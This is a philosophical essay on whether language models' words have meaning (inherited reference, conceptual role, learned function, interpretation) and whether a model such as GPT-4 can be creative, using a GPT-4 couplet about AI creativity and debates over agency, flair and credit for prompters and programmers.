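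Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues against the idea that a word's history can settle its reference. Every sample of water anyone has ever named also contained oxygen, so the history of "water" leads back to oxygen as much as to H₂O, yet the word doesn't refer to oxygen. Appealing to experts doesn't obviously help, because chemists also use "water" loosely, and ordinary speakers would need some way to defer only to the right uses. Ostertag agrees with Kripke that speakers' intentions are essential to fixing reference.

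This is a good objection to the theory that history fully explains reference, but a weaker one to the claim about models. Human speakers have already settled, however they did it, that "water" doesn't mean oxygen. A photocopied page about water isn't ambiguous between the two, even though the copier did nothing to settle the meaning. A model's words could likewise inherit their meaning without the model repeating the process that fixed it.

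### Names that nobody has used before

Unlike a photocopier, a language model writes sentences that nobody has written before. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine how far a model can still be compared to a copying technology. They use "bibliotechnism" for the view that a model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written and has no beliefs or intentions of its own. On that view, its words can only have derivative meaning, meaning that depends on somebody else's.

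A sentence can be new and still get its meaning from human text. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another drawn at random from human text. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it is meaningful because its name and structure both come from people. By contrast, if a program drew every word at random and happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words would have come together by accident, as the ants' trail did.

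So the output must depend on the right feature of the input. Lederman and Mahowald propose that this feature is intelligibility. Grammar isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but unintelligible. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would surely produce gibberish. On this view, a new couplet could be meaningful even if the model that wrote it had no mind.

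New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name and state true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plainly Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, so there was no chain of earlier uses linking the name to him. A purer case would be a model that drew a new picture out of keyboard characters and named its parts, which wouldn't have existed until the model drew them.

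Somebody who wants to keep the meaning derivative can look for a human intention at some other point. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rate a model's answers during training might supply it. But models that have had no such training would probably manage the task too.
- The model's creators might intend its words to be meaningful. But another team could build the same network only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if its output then meant nothing.
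- The user who typed the request might intend the new name to stand for whoever fits the description. But a random process could have generated the request, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- The reader might supply the meaning. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising, but a reader can also make sense of a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand.

The user contributes more to the name's meaning than this allows. In the actual experiment, a user had asked for exactly such a name, and intuitions about requests that come from nowhere are too weak to support much of a conclusion. A description could also explain what the name refers to. Kripke allowed that people can introduce a name by stipulating that it stands for whoever fits a certain description, and Koch thinks a model could do this. Every word in the description of Marion Starlight already has a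 history of use, so only the act of attaching a name to it needs explaining. Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation is that the model intended to attach it, which takes them beyond bibliotechnism.

Even if every objection fails, inherited reference shows only that the words have meaning. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* argues that a model can produce meaningful output without meeting the requirements for having a mind, because it draws on a language that already exists. A sceptic can accept this and still say that the model doesn't understand the poem.

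### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, look for meaning inside the model. They hold that a concept's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, which is how it relates to other concepts. Some concepts seem to have no other source of meaning. No perpetual motion machine has ever existed, yet the phrase has a clear meaning, and anyone who knows some physics can explain why nobody will build one. Similarly, nobody learned what justice or a prime number is by having someone point to an object.

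The role of "frost" includes its links to cold, clear nights, white lawns and dead tomato plants. Text is full of evidence about such links because people write down what they infer and expect. On this view, a model has the concept to the extent that its internal states are related to one another in the same way as the ideas of a person who has it. Piantadosi and Hill therefore say that researchers have to examine how a model's internal states are related to find out whether it has meanings, and that they can't tell from its architecture, training data or training objective.

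Conceptual role directly answers Harnad's example of the learner with the Chinese dictionary. If the pattern of connections is the meaning, the learner doesn't need to find anything beyond the definitions. Conceptual role is also much closer than inherited reference to what people ordinarily expect understanding to involve, since knowing what frost depends on and what it leads to is a large part of understanding frost.

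A common objection to the conceptual role view is that it makes meaning too fragile. If a word's meaning depends on all its links, a person who learns one new fact about tomatoes changes the meaning of "tomato", and with it the meaning of "frost" and, slightly, of every other word. No two people would mean the same thing by any word, and the meanings of a model's words would change with every round of training. Defenders can answer that people need only similar meanings to understand each other, or that only some links count towards meaning. A gardener and a physicist have different ideas of frost but enough in common to discuss it. Defenders must still explain how similar meanings need to be, and how to match one person's concepts with another's before comparing them. Researchers can at least measure the relations between states in a network, which they can't easily do for two people's ideas.

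Another objection is that links between concepts don't determine what would make a sentence true. In the Twin Earth thought experiment, "water" had the same role in people's thinking on both planets before chemistry, but referred to a different liquid on each. The natural answer is to combine the two accounts, so that role supplies one part of meaning and history the other. This would suit a language model well, because it could have the roles in its internal states and inherit the reference from its training text. But combining them means giving up the claim that a model's words could have full meaning without reference.

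Millière and Buckner point out that the philosopher Ned Block, who developed this kind of theory in the 1980s, had doubts about it. He wondered whether conceptual role is meaning or only helps to determine it. His version also required these roles to extend from sensory input to behaviour. A model that reads only text has no sensory input or behaviour in the ordinary sense, though one that takes in photographs and runs programs has something of both.

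Millière and Buckner think the most serious doubt is whether a network has these roles or only imitates them. A person who believes that water expands when it freezes, and that the pipes are full, is making a mistake if they don't worry about a cold night. A network that gives "burst" a high probability after "the pipes froze and" may have drawn that inference, or it may have learned a common phrase.

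### What training to predict can produce

Anyone who commits the redescription fallacy will think that a network can only have picked up phrases, because developers trained it to predict tokens. The mistake is easiest to see in the measure that pretraining tries to reduce, which for each token is

$$\text{loss}=-\ln P(\text{the token that came next})$$

If a model gives "sill" a probability of 0.67 and "sill" is the next word, the loss is about 0.40. Raising the probability to 0.9 reduces the loss to about 0.11. The loss doesn't depend on how the network arrived at its probability, so training will strengthen any internal process that lowers the loss, whether it is a memorised phrase, a rule of rhyme or a rough model of what happens to windows in winter.

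Some text is very hard to predict well without an ability that isn't about text. Suppose the next tokens in a text are the product of two six-digit numbers. There are about 810 billion such pairs, and hardly any of them can have appeared in the training data with their products. A network that reliably predicts the answers has to do something equivalent to arithmetic. The training objective rewards that ability but doesn't guarantee it, so researchers have to test whether a particular network has it.

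Other philosophers have compared training with natural selection, which favours whatever leaves more descendants. People are a product of natural selection, yet they do many things besides reproduce, including mathematics. In the same way, a training objective explains why a network has its abilities without specifying what they all are.

A more careful sceptic accepts all this and argues instead that trained models do well on problems that resemble their training examples and badly on the rest, because they interpolate between cases they have seen and never grasp the underlying structure. Experiments can test this claim, and Millière and Buckner take it seriously, partly because small changes in the wording of a problem have sometimes made a model perform much worse.

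### What an internal state has the job of tracking

Cognitive scientists need to know when a state of a brain or machine represents something. Millière and Buckner describe two conditions on which most theories have converged. The state must reliably carry information about the thing it represents (the information condition), and the rest of the system must use that information in a way that suits that thing (the use condition).

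A model continuing "The keys to the cabinet" should write "are", because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun is singular. If researchers can tell from a certain pattern of activity in the model whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, that pattern meets the information condition. If changing only that pattern from plural to singular makes the model write "is", the pattern also meets the use condition. Many states meet only the information condition. For example, a refrigerator's hum carries information about whether the motor is running, but the refrigerator doesn't use the hum.

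The two conditions together are not enough, because a representation must also be able to be wrong. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog whose brain enters a certain state when a fly passes, and the frog snaps at the fly. Sometimes a bee sets off the same state, and the frog snaps at the bee. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee", and the frog has made no mistake. By that rule, no state could ever misrepresent anything, because anything that set it off would count as part of what it represented.

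The usual solution is to ask what the state is for. Frogs have it because snapping at flies fed their ancestors, so its job is to detect flies, and something has gone wrong when a bee triggers it. By the same reasoning, a heart that doesn't pump is failing at its job, even though nobody designed hearts.

Training is also a process of selection. It strengthens the internal states that improve the results and weakens the others. If training kept a state because it tracked frost, and tracking frost improved the results, then the state's function is to track frost, and it is wrong when it occurs and there is no frost. The state would be about frost whether or not anybody intended it to be.

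The philosopher Patrick Butlin doubts that learning to predict text could give a state this kind of function. His doubt doesn't depend on the redescription fallacy, because he can accept that a network acquires remarkable abilities and still ask what its states were selected to track. For example, there is an old, false belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If most people who mention the subject repeat the error, pretraining favours a state that tracks what people write about the wall over one that tracks what an astronaut could see, because the first predicts the text better.

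Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière answer this doubt in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). As Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, later training can link a model's internal states to the world outside the text, which training on prediction doesn't do. When people rank a model's answers partly by accuracy, training keeps states that contribute to accurate answers, and accuracy depends on how things are outside the text. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that Mollo and Millière think some models can form this link in limited domains without human rankings. They take no position on whether such models understand anything.

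Harnad and the robot reply recommend giving a model a camera or a body. The argument implies that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for the model's states to be about the world. A model could have a camera without a history of training that favoured tracking what the camera sees, and a model that works only with text could have the right history.

Lederman and Mahowald object to giving this stage of training so much weight. Models that haven't been through it also write what looks like meaningful text about Shakespeare, and it seems odd that human rankings should make the difference. This objection has much more force for a model's words than for its internal states, because an untuned model's words could inherit their reference even if its states did nothing beyond tracking text.

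A more serious difficulty is that selection can leave it unclear what a state represents. Nearly every small dark moving thing in a frog's pond is a fly, so selection would have favoured a detector of small dark moving things just as strongly as a detector of flies. Human rankings raise the same problem. Training on them favours states that track the truth when the rankers can tell true answers from false ones, but otherwise it favours states that track what the rankers find convincing. The case for learned function is therefore strongest when the score comes from a direct test, such as running a program or mechanically checking a proof, and weakest when it depends on someone's impression of a poem.

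Tying meaning to history also has an odd result. If an accident produced a network with exactly the same weights as a trained one, it would write the same couplets, but its states would be about nothing. Buckner has proposed looking forward instead, so that a state represents whatever it is coming to indicate more reliably as the system corrects its errors. On this view, the accidental network's states would have meaning only if it kept learning. Many models keep the same weights after release, so they would have to correct their errors within a conversation for their states to have meaning.

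### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

Lederman and Mahowald explain "Marion Starlight" using interpretationism, which they trace to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, among others. On this view, roughly, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them, and that it is rational, explains its behaviour well. An explanation is good if it is simple and would also make accurate predictions in a wide range of other circumstances.

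Gravity explains an apple's fall as simply as saying that the apple wants to reach the ground, and it predicts more. But when a woman buys a cup of coffee, an explanation in terms of her cells would be hopelessly complicated. It is far better to say that she wants coffee and believes the shop sells it. Interpretationists conclude that she has beliefs and the apple doesn't. In 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy applied the same reasoning to machines. He thought that ascribing beliefs to machines was most useful when their inner workings were obscure, and that it was legitimate but rather pointless for a thermostat.

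The hypothesis that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre is short and predicts a good deal. For example, if asked, the model should give Arras as Starlight's birthplace and law as Starlight's profession. An explanation in terms of billions of weights would be exact but of little use. Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs and intentions.

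Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever went much further in 2025. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". According to Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever argue that people reliably recognise when somebody has answered a question, and recognise it as easily in ChatGPT as in each other. Answering a question means acting on beliefs and intentions, so on this argument anyone justified in saying that ChatGPT answers questions is also justified in saying that it has beliefs and intentions.

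The argument seems to use "answer" in two senses. In the loose sense, a pocket calculator answers a sum, but this doesn't show that it has beliefs. In the strict sense, answering requires beliefs, so a sceptic will deny that ChatGPT has answered anything. The way people naturally talk about machines doesn't settle which sense applies, because people also happily say that a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup, as Mandelkern and Linzen remark.

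Interpretationists also have to account for inconsistent answers. Millière and Buckner report a worry that a model's answers change with the wording of a question, which doesn't fit the idea of a stable belief. On an interpretationist view, this is evidence that the model lacks the belief, because ascribing it no longer predicts what the model will do.

Block raised a deeper problem in 1981. He imagined a machine whose memory contains every sensible conversation of a certain length. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would seem as intelligent as any person, but it only finds matching strings, and Block thought it obviously had no intelligence of its own. If he is right, behaviour alone isn't enough for something to have beliefs.

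No one could build this machine. Even with only ten sensible choices for each next word, a hundred-word conversation could go $10^{100}$ ways, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Language models aren't machines of this kind. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is limited and they also write text found nowhere in their training data. Stored answers therefore can't explain most of what a model writes.

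That reply supports inferring beliefs from behaviour in practice, because it removes the rival explanation that Block described. But Block's machine only has to be conceivable to be a counterexample to interpretationism as a theory of what beliefs are. An interpretationist can either insist that the machine would have beliefs, which few people find credible, or add a condition on how a system produces its behaviour. Adding that condition makes evidence about the network's internal workings relevant, and it moves interpretationism closer to the accounts based on conceptual role and learned function.

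### Original and derived intentionality

On the inherited-reference account, a model's words have only derived intentionality, because they get it from the people who wrote the training text. The other three accounts would give the model some intentionality of its own, though each can be challenged. A state's conceptual role belongs to the model, but Twin Earth suggests that this role doesn't settle which particular things in the world the state refers to. Critics of the learned-function account can say that the states' functions come from the developers' purposes, because developers chose what to reward. Its defenders can answer that a farmer who breeds sheepdogs also chooses what to reward, and the dogs still see the sheep for themselves. Dennett rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality, holding that human minds owe their intentionality to natural selection much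 as artefacts owe theirs to designers.

| Account | What makes something about frost | Original or derived | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited reference | The word "frost" continues a human practice of using it for frost | Derived | Whether the model's use of words stays continuous with human use, and whether passing on a word takes an intention |
| Conceptual role | An internal state is linked to other states as the idea of frost is linked to other ideas | Original, but perhaps without reference to things in the world | Comparison of the relations between internal states with the relations between a person's concepts |
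| Learned function | Training kept a state because it tracked frost | Original, unless its job is only the developers' purpose at second hand | Whether the state carries the information, whether the model uses it, whether errors trace back to it, and what the training rewarded |
| Interpretation | Ascribing beliefs about frost is the best explanation of what the model does | Original, for those who accept the distinction | Behaviour in many new situations and under changes of wording; if Block is right, also how the model produces it |

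## Whether creating requires an agent who intends the work

Some philosophers accept the intentional agency condition, the claim that only an agent acting on its own intentions can be creative. An intention here is a purpose, such as finishing a poem, rather than the property of being about something. On this view, a couplet about frost would not be creative if nobody meant to write it, even if it meant what it seems to mean.

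The agency condition has stronger and weaker versions, and a language model might fail one and meet another. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, require a creative work to be the non-accidental result of somebody's agency. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, reject a stronger version, in which the agent must consciously represent and desire its goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more philosophers explicitly endorse an agency condition than any other condition on how a creative work comes about. Only a handful do, though, and none of the psychologists whose definitions the encyclopedia surveys mentions agency.

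A real example makes the dispute easier to follow. Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes asking GPT-4 in late 2023 for a good poem of about twelve lines on whether AI is genuinely creative. It began:

> In silicon and code, a spark ignites,
> An artful birth, where creativity unites

Langland-Hassan admits that a professional poet would probably think the poem bad, but he says it meets the standard people use when they call an ordinary adult creative. The opening couplet barely meets that standard. A spark is a stock image for a new idea, and "unites" seems to be there for the rhyme, since it is unclear from the line what creativity unites. But the couplet still works as a test case, because most of the dispute is about how a work came to exist.

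### Accidents and praise

The philosopher Berys Gaut imagines someone walking through a studio and knocking over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to make a beautiful and original picture. The picture is new and valuable, so it meets the standard definition of creativity, but Gaut says the person was only lucky, not creative. Pearson and colleagues count this case among the strongest for the condition that creating requires an agent who intends the work. Gaut also considers a tree with an elegant canopy of leaves. The tree has no beliefs or desires, so on his view it isn't acting and therefore can't be acting creatively.

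The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of a snowboarder whose tracks make a pleasing pattern when seen from high above. The snowboarder is an agent who meant to go down the hill but did not know about the pattern.

Paul and Stokes explain these verdicts by what people do when they call something creative. Their argument has four steps:

1. To call something creative is to praise someone for it.
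2. Praise is appropriate only for someone who is responsible for what they did.
3. Being responsible for a work, in this sense, requires having acted intentionally in making it.
4. So a work is creative only if an agent acted intentionally in making it.

They test the idea on example sentences. Someone who says "That sunset is creative" seems to be talking nonsense, and someone who says that *Guernica* is creative but that no one is responsible for it seems to misunderstand the word. They also look at how people defend their judgements. If Maggie calls Jackson Pollock's *White Light* creative and Phil asks why, she will probably describe how Pollock dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor, and what he was trying to express. Finally, they imagine a world whose inhabitants make everything people make here, but by pure instinct, as easily as breathing. They think that such a world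 would contain no creativity. They say that none of these arguments is conclusive by itself.

Gaut's spill is a good reason not to call a person creative just because they produced something new and valuable, but it doesn't show that creativity requires an intention. The person who made the spill also used no skill and could not have done it again. Someone who thinks creativity requires skill, or the ability to repeat the result, can therefore exclude the spill without requiring an intention.

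The argument from praise works only if calling something creative gives it credit, as praising a firefighter for a rescue does. Some praise may only express admiration, such as praise for a singer's natural voice. Whether anyone deserves credit if determinism is true is a separate question. Pearson and colleagues think that when people call software creative, they approve of what it can do without implying that it deserves anything. Currie and Turner, in *Creativity Without Agency*, use examples from evolution to argue that creativity doesn't require the sort of agency that deserves praise or blame.

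The sunset sentence may sound absurd for reasons that don't apply to software. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played the champion Lee Sedol and made a move that no human player would have made. *Can AI Create with flair?* (Helliwell 2026) quotes Lee's reaction: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Someone who says the move was creative even though nobody intended it may be wrong, but doesn't seem to misunderstand the word "creative".

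### How much intention a creator needs

Many artists say they don't plan their best work. Langland-Hassan quotes the songwriter Neil Young, who sits down to write and stops as soon as he notices himself thinking. Paul Simon consciously tries not to think about what a song should say. Langland-Hassan concludes that work that comes from the subconscious this way isn't intentional.

Young may not intend a particular line, but he does sit down to write a song, and he decides when to stop. His example therefore rules out only the requirement that an artist intend each detail in advance. Gaut can accept the example, because he agrees that a creative person can't be following an exact plan.

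A condition that requires only a general purpose is easier for a model to meet. If we suppose that GPT-4 was trying to write a rhymed poem about AI, we can explain a good deal about its couplet, and on the interpretationist view of Dennett and Davidson that would be a reason to credit it with the intention. Helliwell (2025) instead argues in *Creativity, Agency, and AI* that the reasons for including agency in a theory of creativity support requiring only a minimal kind. A system with this kind of agency is directed at a goal but need not have the mental states that intentional action requires.

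Defenders of the condition reply that being directed at a goal only looks like agency. *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Thomson-Jones 2026) gives a version of this reply that accounts for human artists who work under strict rules. On this view, rules don't prevent creativity, but the artist who follows them must be an agent, and the rules of generative AI only model some functions of agency. This resembles Searle's distinction between simulating a mind and having one, and its defenders similarly have to explain what a model of goal-directed behaviour leaves out when the system really does pursue and reach the goal.

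In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, Stokes and Paul applied their argument to image generators in 2021. As Langland-Hassan quotes them, they concluded that it isn't clear that these programs are creative because it isn't clear that they are agents.

A model might lack consciousness. The writer Erik Hoel compares admiring AI images to seeing faces in rocks. He says a sculptor is conscious and can express a view, unlike wind and rain. In a 2026 paper, the philosopher Tom McClelland asks whether artificial creativity requires artificial consciousness. According to Pearson and colleagues, he argues that defenders of artificial creativity lose nothing by saying that agency doesn't require consciousness, but that opponents can simply deny this, which results in a "dialectical stalemate".

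Earlier, McClelland (2024) argued in *Agnosticism about artificial consciousness* that solid evidence about whether an AI is conscious is hard to get, and that agnosticism is the only justifiable position. If McClelland is right, anyone who uses the conscious version of the condition to deny that models are creative should instead be agnostic about whether they are.

### Flair, and where understanding comes in

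Gaut's own argument against creative computers appeals to understanding. He holds that creativity requires not only novelty and value but also what he calls flair, meaning that the maker has a relevant purpose, some understanding or skill, some judgement in applying any rules, and an ability to evaluate the work.

The need for a purpose excludes the spilled paint. The need for understanding or skill excludes Charles Goodyear, who, according to Gaut, discovered how to vulcanise rubber by mixing it with one available material after another. The need for judgement excludes painting by numbers, and the need to evaluate one's work excludes a chimpanzee that keeps adding paint until its trainer takes the picture away.

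Gaut argued that if Searle is right and computers can't understand anything, they can't be creative either. Helliwell replies that Searle's argument is far from settled, and that skill might take the place of understanding in Gaut's account. Gaut gives four marks of a skill: not everyone has it, having it is an accomplishment, people can practise it, and people can learn it. Helliwell thinks some image generators have all four. She also argues that skill doesn't depend on understanding, since great athletes often make poor coaches and a fine actor may be unable to explain a performance.

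These examples show that a skilled person may be unable to explain what they do, but that person may still understand it. A tennis player who can't teach still knows, in some sense, what will happen to the ball if she changes her grip. Many philosophers regard this grasp of what depends on what as the core of understanding. On an ability-based account, skill with words would itself be a kind of understanding. So Helliwell's substitution may bring back much of what she wanted to leave out, though probably nothing that Searle's argument would rule out.

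Evaluation is a harder requirement for GPT-4's couplet to meet. Helliwell's example is a pair of networks, one that makes images and another that scores how well they pass for images from the training set. The scoring happens during training and rewards resemblance to existing pictures, so it doesn't assess whether a new picture works. A model that writes a couplet straight out, one token at a time, has no separate step for assessing it. Franceschelli and Musolesi, however, describe agents that evaluate an answer and keep working until they accept it, and say that this loop closely resembles the creative process described by the psychologist Teresa Amabile.

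Amy Kind, another philosopher, connects creativity with the ability to explain one's choices. She says that people learn that others have used their imagination by talking to them about how they worked. Judging whether a machine is creative may therefore have to wait until machines can explain how they arrived at their output. When Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 about its poem, it gave a long list of reasons. One was that it had chosen to rhyme alternate lines, but the poem rhymes in couplets.

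The mistake is good evidence that the explanation did not accurately describe how the model wrote the poem. It is also worse than a songwriter saying that a tune came from nowhere, because GPT-4 could have checked the rhymes against the text. Still, if Young and Simon are creative, creativity can't strictly require being able to explain one's work. That ability makes more sense as evidence of creativity, which is how Pearson and colleagues treat it.

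### Curiosity, a social world and a living body

Other philosophers add requirements that a model might not meet even if it had intentions. Brainard, whom Pearson and colleagues cite, says that creativity requires curiosity. GPT-4 wrote its couplet because a user asked for it, and there is no sign that it wanted to find anything out.

People often take on creative work for reasons other than curiosity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Paul McCready, who invented a prize-winning human-powered aircraft to pay his debts. Gaut adds the Polish codebreakers who worked on the Enigma cipher out of fear of a German invasion. Brainard could answer that McCready must have become curious about flight once he started, which is plausible but harder to establish.

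Sean Kelly emphasizes society's role in creativity in *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019). He says the composer Arnold Schoenberg was a great innovator because listeners could hear in his new method a vision of what the world should be. Schoenberg didn't have to be conscious of responding to his times, but people must be able to interpret his music that way. Kelly thinks it would be a mistake to interpret a machine's music this way. He argues that listeners who know an algorithm produced it can't accept it as a vision of human good, just as they couldn't call a monkey a great playwright for accidentally typing out *Othello*.

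The comparison with the monkey assumes that algorithmic output is accidental or arbitrary, which is part of the dispute. Kelly's remarks about society don't support that assumption, because an audience could find a model's work as timely as Schoenberg's. Kelly is also discussing only the highest kind of creativity. He allows that an AI might count as a creative mathematician if it found a clever solution to an important open problem and experts confirmed it. By that standard, some AI systems now have a claim to be creative mathematicians, even if their creativity isn't comparable to Schoenberg's.

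In *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity*, Zappulli argues that creativity is rooted in perception and belongs only to living beings. He draws on a story from the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese text from before 221 BCE, in which a man called Huizi receives a gourd that weighs more than a hundred pounds. Huizi tries the usual uses for a gourd, first as a water container and then as a ladle, and destroys it when both fail. Zhuangzi asks why he didn't float on it across rivers and lakes. For Zappulli, creativity is this ability to see a thing in a new way, and it requires a living body that can experiment with different ways of grasping the world.

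The story illustrates well the difference between running through familiar uses and finding a new one. It supports the claim about bodies less. Huizi needed a body to discover that the full gourd was too heavy to lift, but Zhuangzi found the solution just by hearing about the problem. A language model could be in Zhuangzi's position, needing someone else to encounter the problem and describe it.

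The psychologist Mark Runco calls what AI produces "artificial creativity" and "pseudo-creativity", because machines have no intentions. His phrase in *Theoretical Overlap and Pragmatic Discrepancies Among Philosophy, Psychology, and Engineering* is "ostensible creativity of AI". "Artificial" can describe a real thing from an unusual source, like artificial light, or an imitation, like artificial flowers. Runco means something closer to an imitation, but to show that this is the right comparison, he needs the condition that creativity requires intentional agency.

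Many of these demands fall under what Franceschelli and Musolesi call ontological creativity, which concerns the process, the person and the surroundings behind a work. They contrast it with functionalist creativity, which concerns only whether the work is new, valuable and surprising. (This isn't the functionalism about minds that Searle attacked.) They think agents built on language models fall short of ontological creativity because the agents work only on tasks that come from outside, don't learn from one task to the next, and don't act intentionally. Franceschelli and Musolesi link all three shortcomings to a lack of consciousness. They say intelligence may be enough to do something creative, but on stricter definitions being creative also requires sentience.

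The distinction explains why two people can agree about a couplet but disagree about whether a model is creative. The three shortcomings don't matter equally to a single work. A poet who could no longer form new memories might still write a creative line, so continual learning seems to matter more for a creative career than for one couplet.

### Judging by product, tuning or ability

Amabile would judge the couplet without asking any of these questions. In a passage that Pearson and colleagues quote, she writes that judges of creativity "shouldn't need to know where a product came from". A product counts as creative if they find it new by the standards of its field and appropriate to the task. On this view, understanding matters only as a possible cause of good work.

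A judge who saw only the canvas would call Gaut's paint spill creative, which is a difficulty for Amabile's view. Her defenders can consistently accept this and say that the painting is creative although nobody was creative in making it. But they then have no answer for people who ask whether the language model was creative.

Langland-Hassan argues that a work can be unintended without being an accident. If someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, it is no accident that the notes harmonise. In his view, training tunes a network in a similar way, by adjusting millions of connections, and genes and experience have tuned Neil Young. A song or a couplet can come from that tuning even if nobody intended it. The paint pots in Gaut's studio, by contrast, had not been tuned to make pictures.

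This is a good answer to the assumption that anything unintended must be luck, but it is too broad as a full account of creativity. Natural selection has tuned trees to grow canopies, and a guitar can be put in an open tuning, but neither is creative. Pearson and colleagues also object that one good result could still be a fluke, or the first of many near-identical ones.

Their own proposal is that creativity is an ability. To call a system creative, on this account, is to infer that its internal organisation enables it to produce new and valuable things repeatedly, in a way that is directed at a goal and not random. They list six signs of such an ability:

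- **Repeated performance.** The system has succeeded several times, which makes luck unlikely.
- **Controlled unpredictability.** It neither follows a fixed routine nor produces things at random.
- **Intentions.** It stated an aim, or accepted a request, before it succeeded.
- **Reflective understanding.** It can explain afterwards how and why it made the work.
- **Design.** Someone built it to produce new and valuable things.
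- **Responsiveness.** It changes its approach when it meets an obstacle or a complaint.

None of the six is necessary. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but readers can infer that *Wuthering Heights* was no fluke because she planned it carefully and solved many problems in writing it. The account explains why Maggie talks about Pollock's aims when Phil questions her judgement, since Pollock's aims are evidence of his ability. It also explains why people are more confident about human creativity, because they usually know more about how people work.

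Pearson and colleagues' account stays closer to the agency condition than its conclusion suggests. They require the ability to be directed at a goal, and they use "agent" for any goal-directed system, so they give up only the demand for conscious intentions. They also call evolution creative, although it has no goals. If "goal-directed" means only "not random", evolution qualifies, but then Gaut's tree probably does too.

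Pearson and colleagues give how people now talk as one reason for their proposal. They compared how often "creative AI" and phrases such as "creative painter" appear in Google's collection of digitised books and in a large collection of online news. In the books, use of "creative AI" rose sharply from about 2017. They admit that some of these uses may come from writers denying that AI is creative, and that others may not reflect anyone's considered opinion.

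The counts deserve little weight for other reasons too. "Creative AI" can simply be a name for software used in the arts, as "creative writing" is the name of a subject. Writers were also mentioning all kinds of AI more often by then, and the counts stop in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They are therefore very weak evidence about whether people think AI is creative, and no evidence about whether it is.

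In a 2022 survey by Caterina Moruzzi, people rated artificial agents well below humans for both agency and creativity, and the two ratings tended to rise and fall together. This suggests that agency affects people's judgements of creativity, but not that they consider agency a requirement.

### Programmers and prompters

If the model had no intentions, perhaps the relevant intentions were someone else's. Pearson and colleagues discuss the view that the creativity in AI output belongs to the people who write the programs, choose the training data and write the prompts.

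This seems right for some machines. Langland-Hassan considers a computer that follows a list of if-then instructions, and argues that whoever wrote the list must already have had all the interesting outputs in mind. That is too strong, since even a short program can produce results its author never worked out. But the programmer did at least choose the rules, whereas nobody chose a rule that made GPT-4 end its line on "unites".

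Pearson and colleagues object that neither programmers nor prompters can foresee what a large model will produce, so they can't have intended it. But poets can't foresee their own lines either, so if a lack of foresight meant that programmers had no claim to the couplet, poets would have no claim to their poems.

A more useful question is who made the choices that gave the work its novelty and value. OpenAI's staff chose training methods that made competent verse more likely, but they made no decision about this poem. Langland-Hassan chose the subject and approximate length, and asked for the poem to be good. His request explains why the couplet is about AI, but not why it rhymes or uses the image of a spark, so he was more like a patron commissioning a portrait than the painter. The people who wrote the training text supplied that stock image and the habit of rhyming, though probably none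 of them wrote these two lines.

In other cases the prompter does much more. Kelly describes how the singer Taryn Southern wrote the lyrics for an album and repeatedly adjusted the music software until it produced what she wanted. He compares such software to a trumpet, which helps a musician be creative but isn't creative itself. A writer who rejects forty-nine of a model's drafts and rewrites the fiftieth has likewise made many of the choices that matter. Pearson and colleagues accept that people may deserve the credit when they build or curate a small model and prompt it themselves. Franceschelli and Musolesi go further and say the most creative outputs so far have come from careful prompting.

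A subtler version of the view concerns where a system's goals come from. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017), in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, observed that creative programs generally couldn't explain why they were creating anything without referring to their designers' values and goals. GPT-4's tendency to do what users ask also came from its developers. But a child whose parents taught her to love music got that goal from them, and her songs are still hers. If she differs from the model, it must be because she has made the goal her own, and it isn't obvious what that would involve for a model.

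Even if no person deserves credit for the couplet, the model may not deserve it either. Someone who accepts the intentional agency condition can say that nobody was creative here, just as nobody was creative in making the snowboarder's pattern. The table applies the main accounts to the couplet.

| Account | What it asks | Verdict on the couplet |
|---|---|---|
| Product alone | Is it new, and does it suit the task? | Slightly creative: the wording is probably new and it suits the request, but the imagery is stock |
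| Conscious intention | Did its maker consciously intend it? | Not creative, unless GPT-4 was conscious |
| Minimal agency | Was its maker directed at a goal? | Could be creative, since GPT-4 was producing a rhymed poem on a set subject |
| Gaut's flair | Did its maker have a purpose, understanding or skill, judgement and an ability to evaluate? | Not creative if understanding is required and Searle is right; doubtful otherwise, because GPT-4 had no separate step for assessing the lines |
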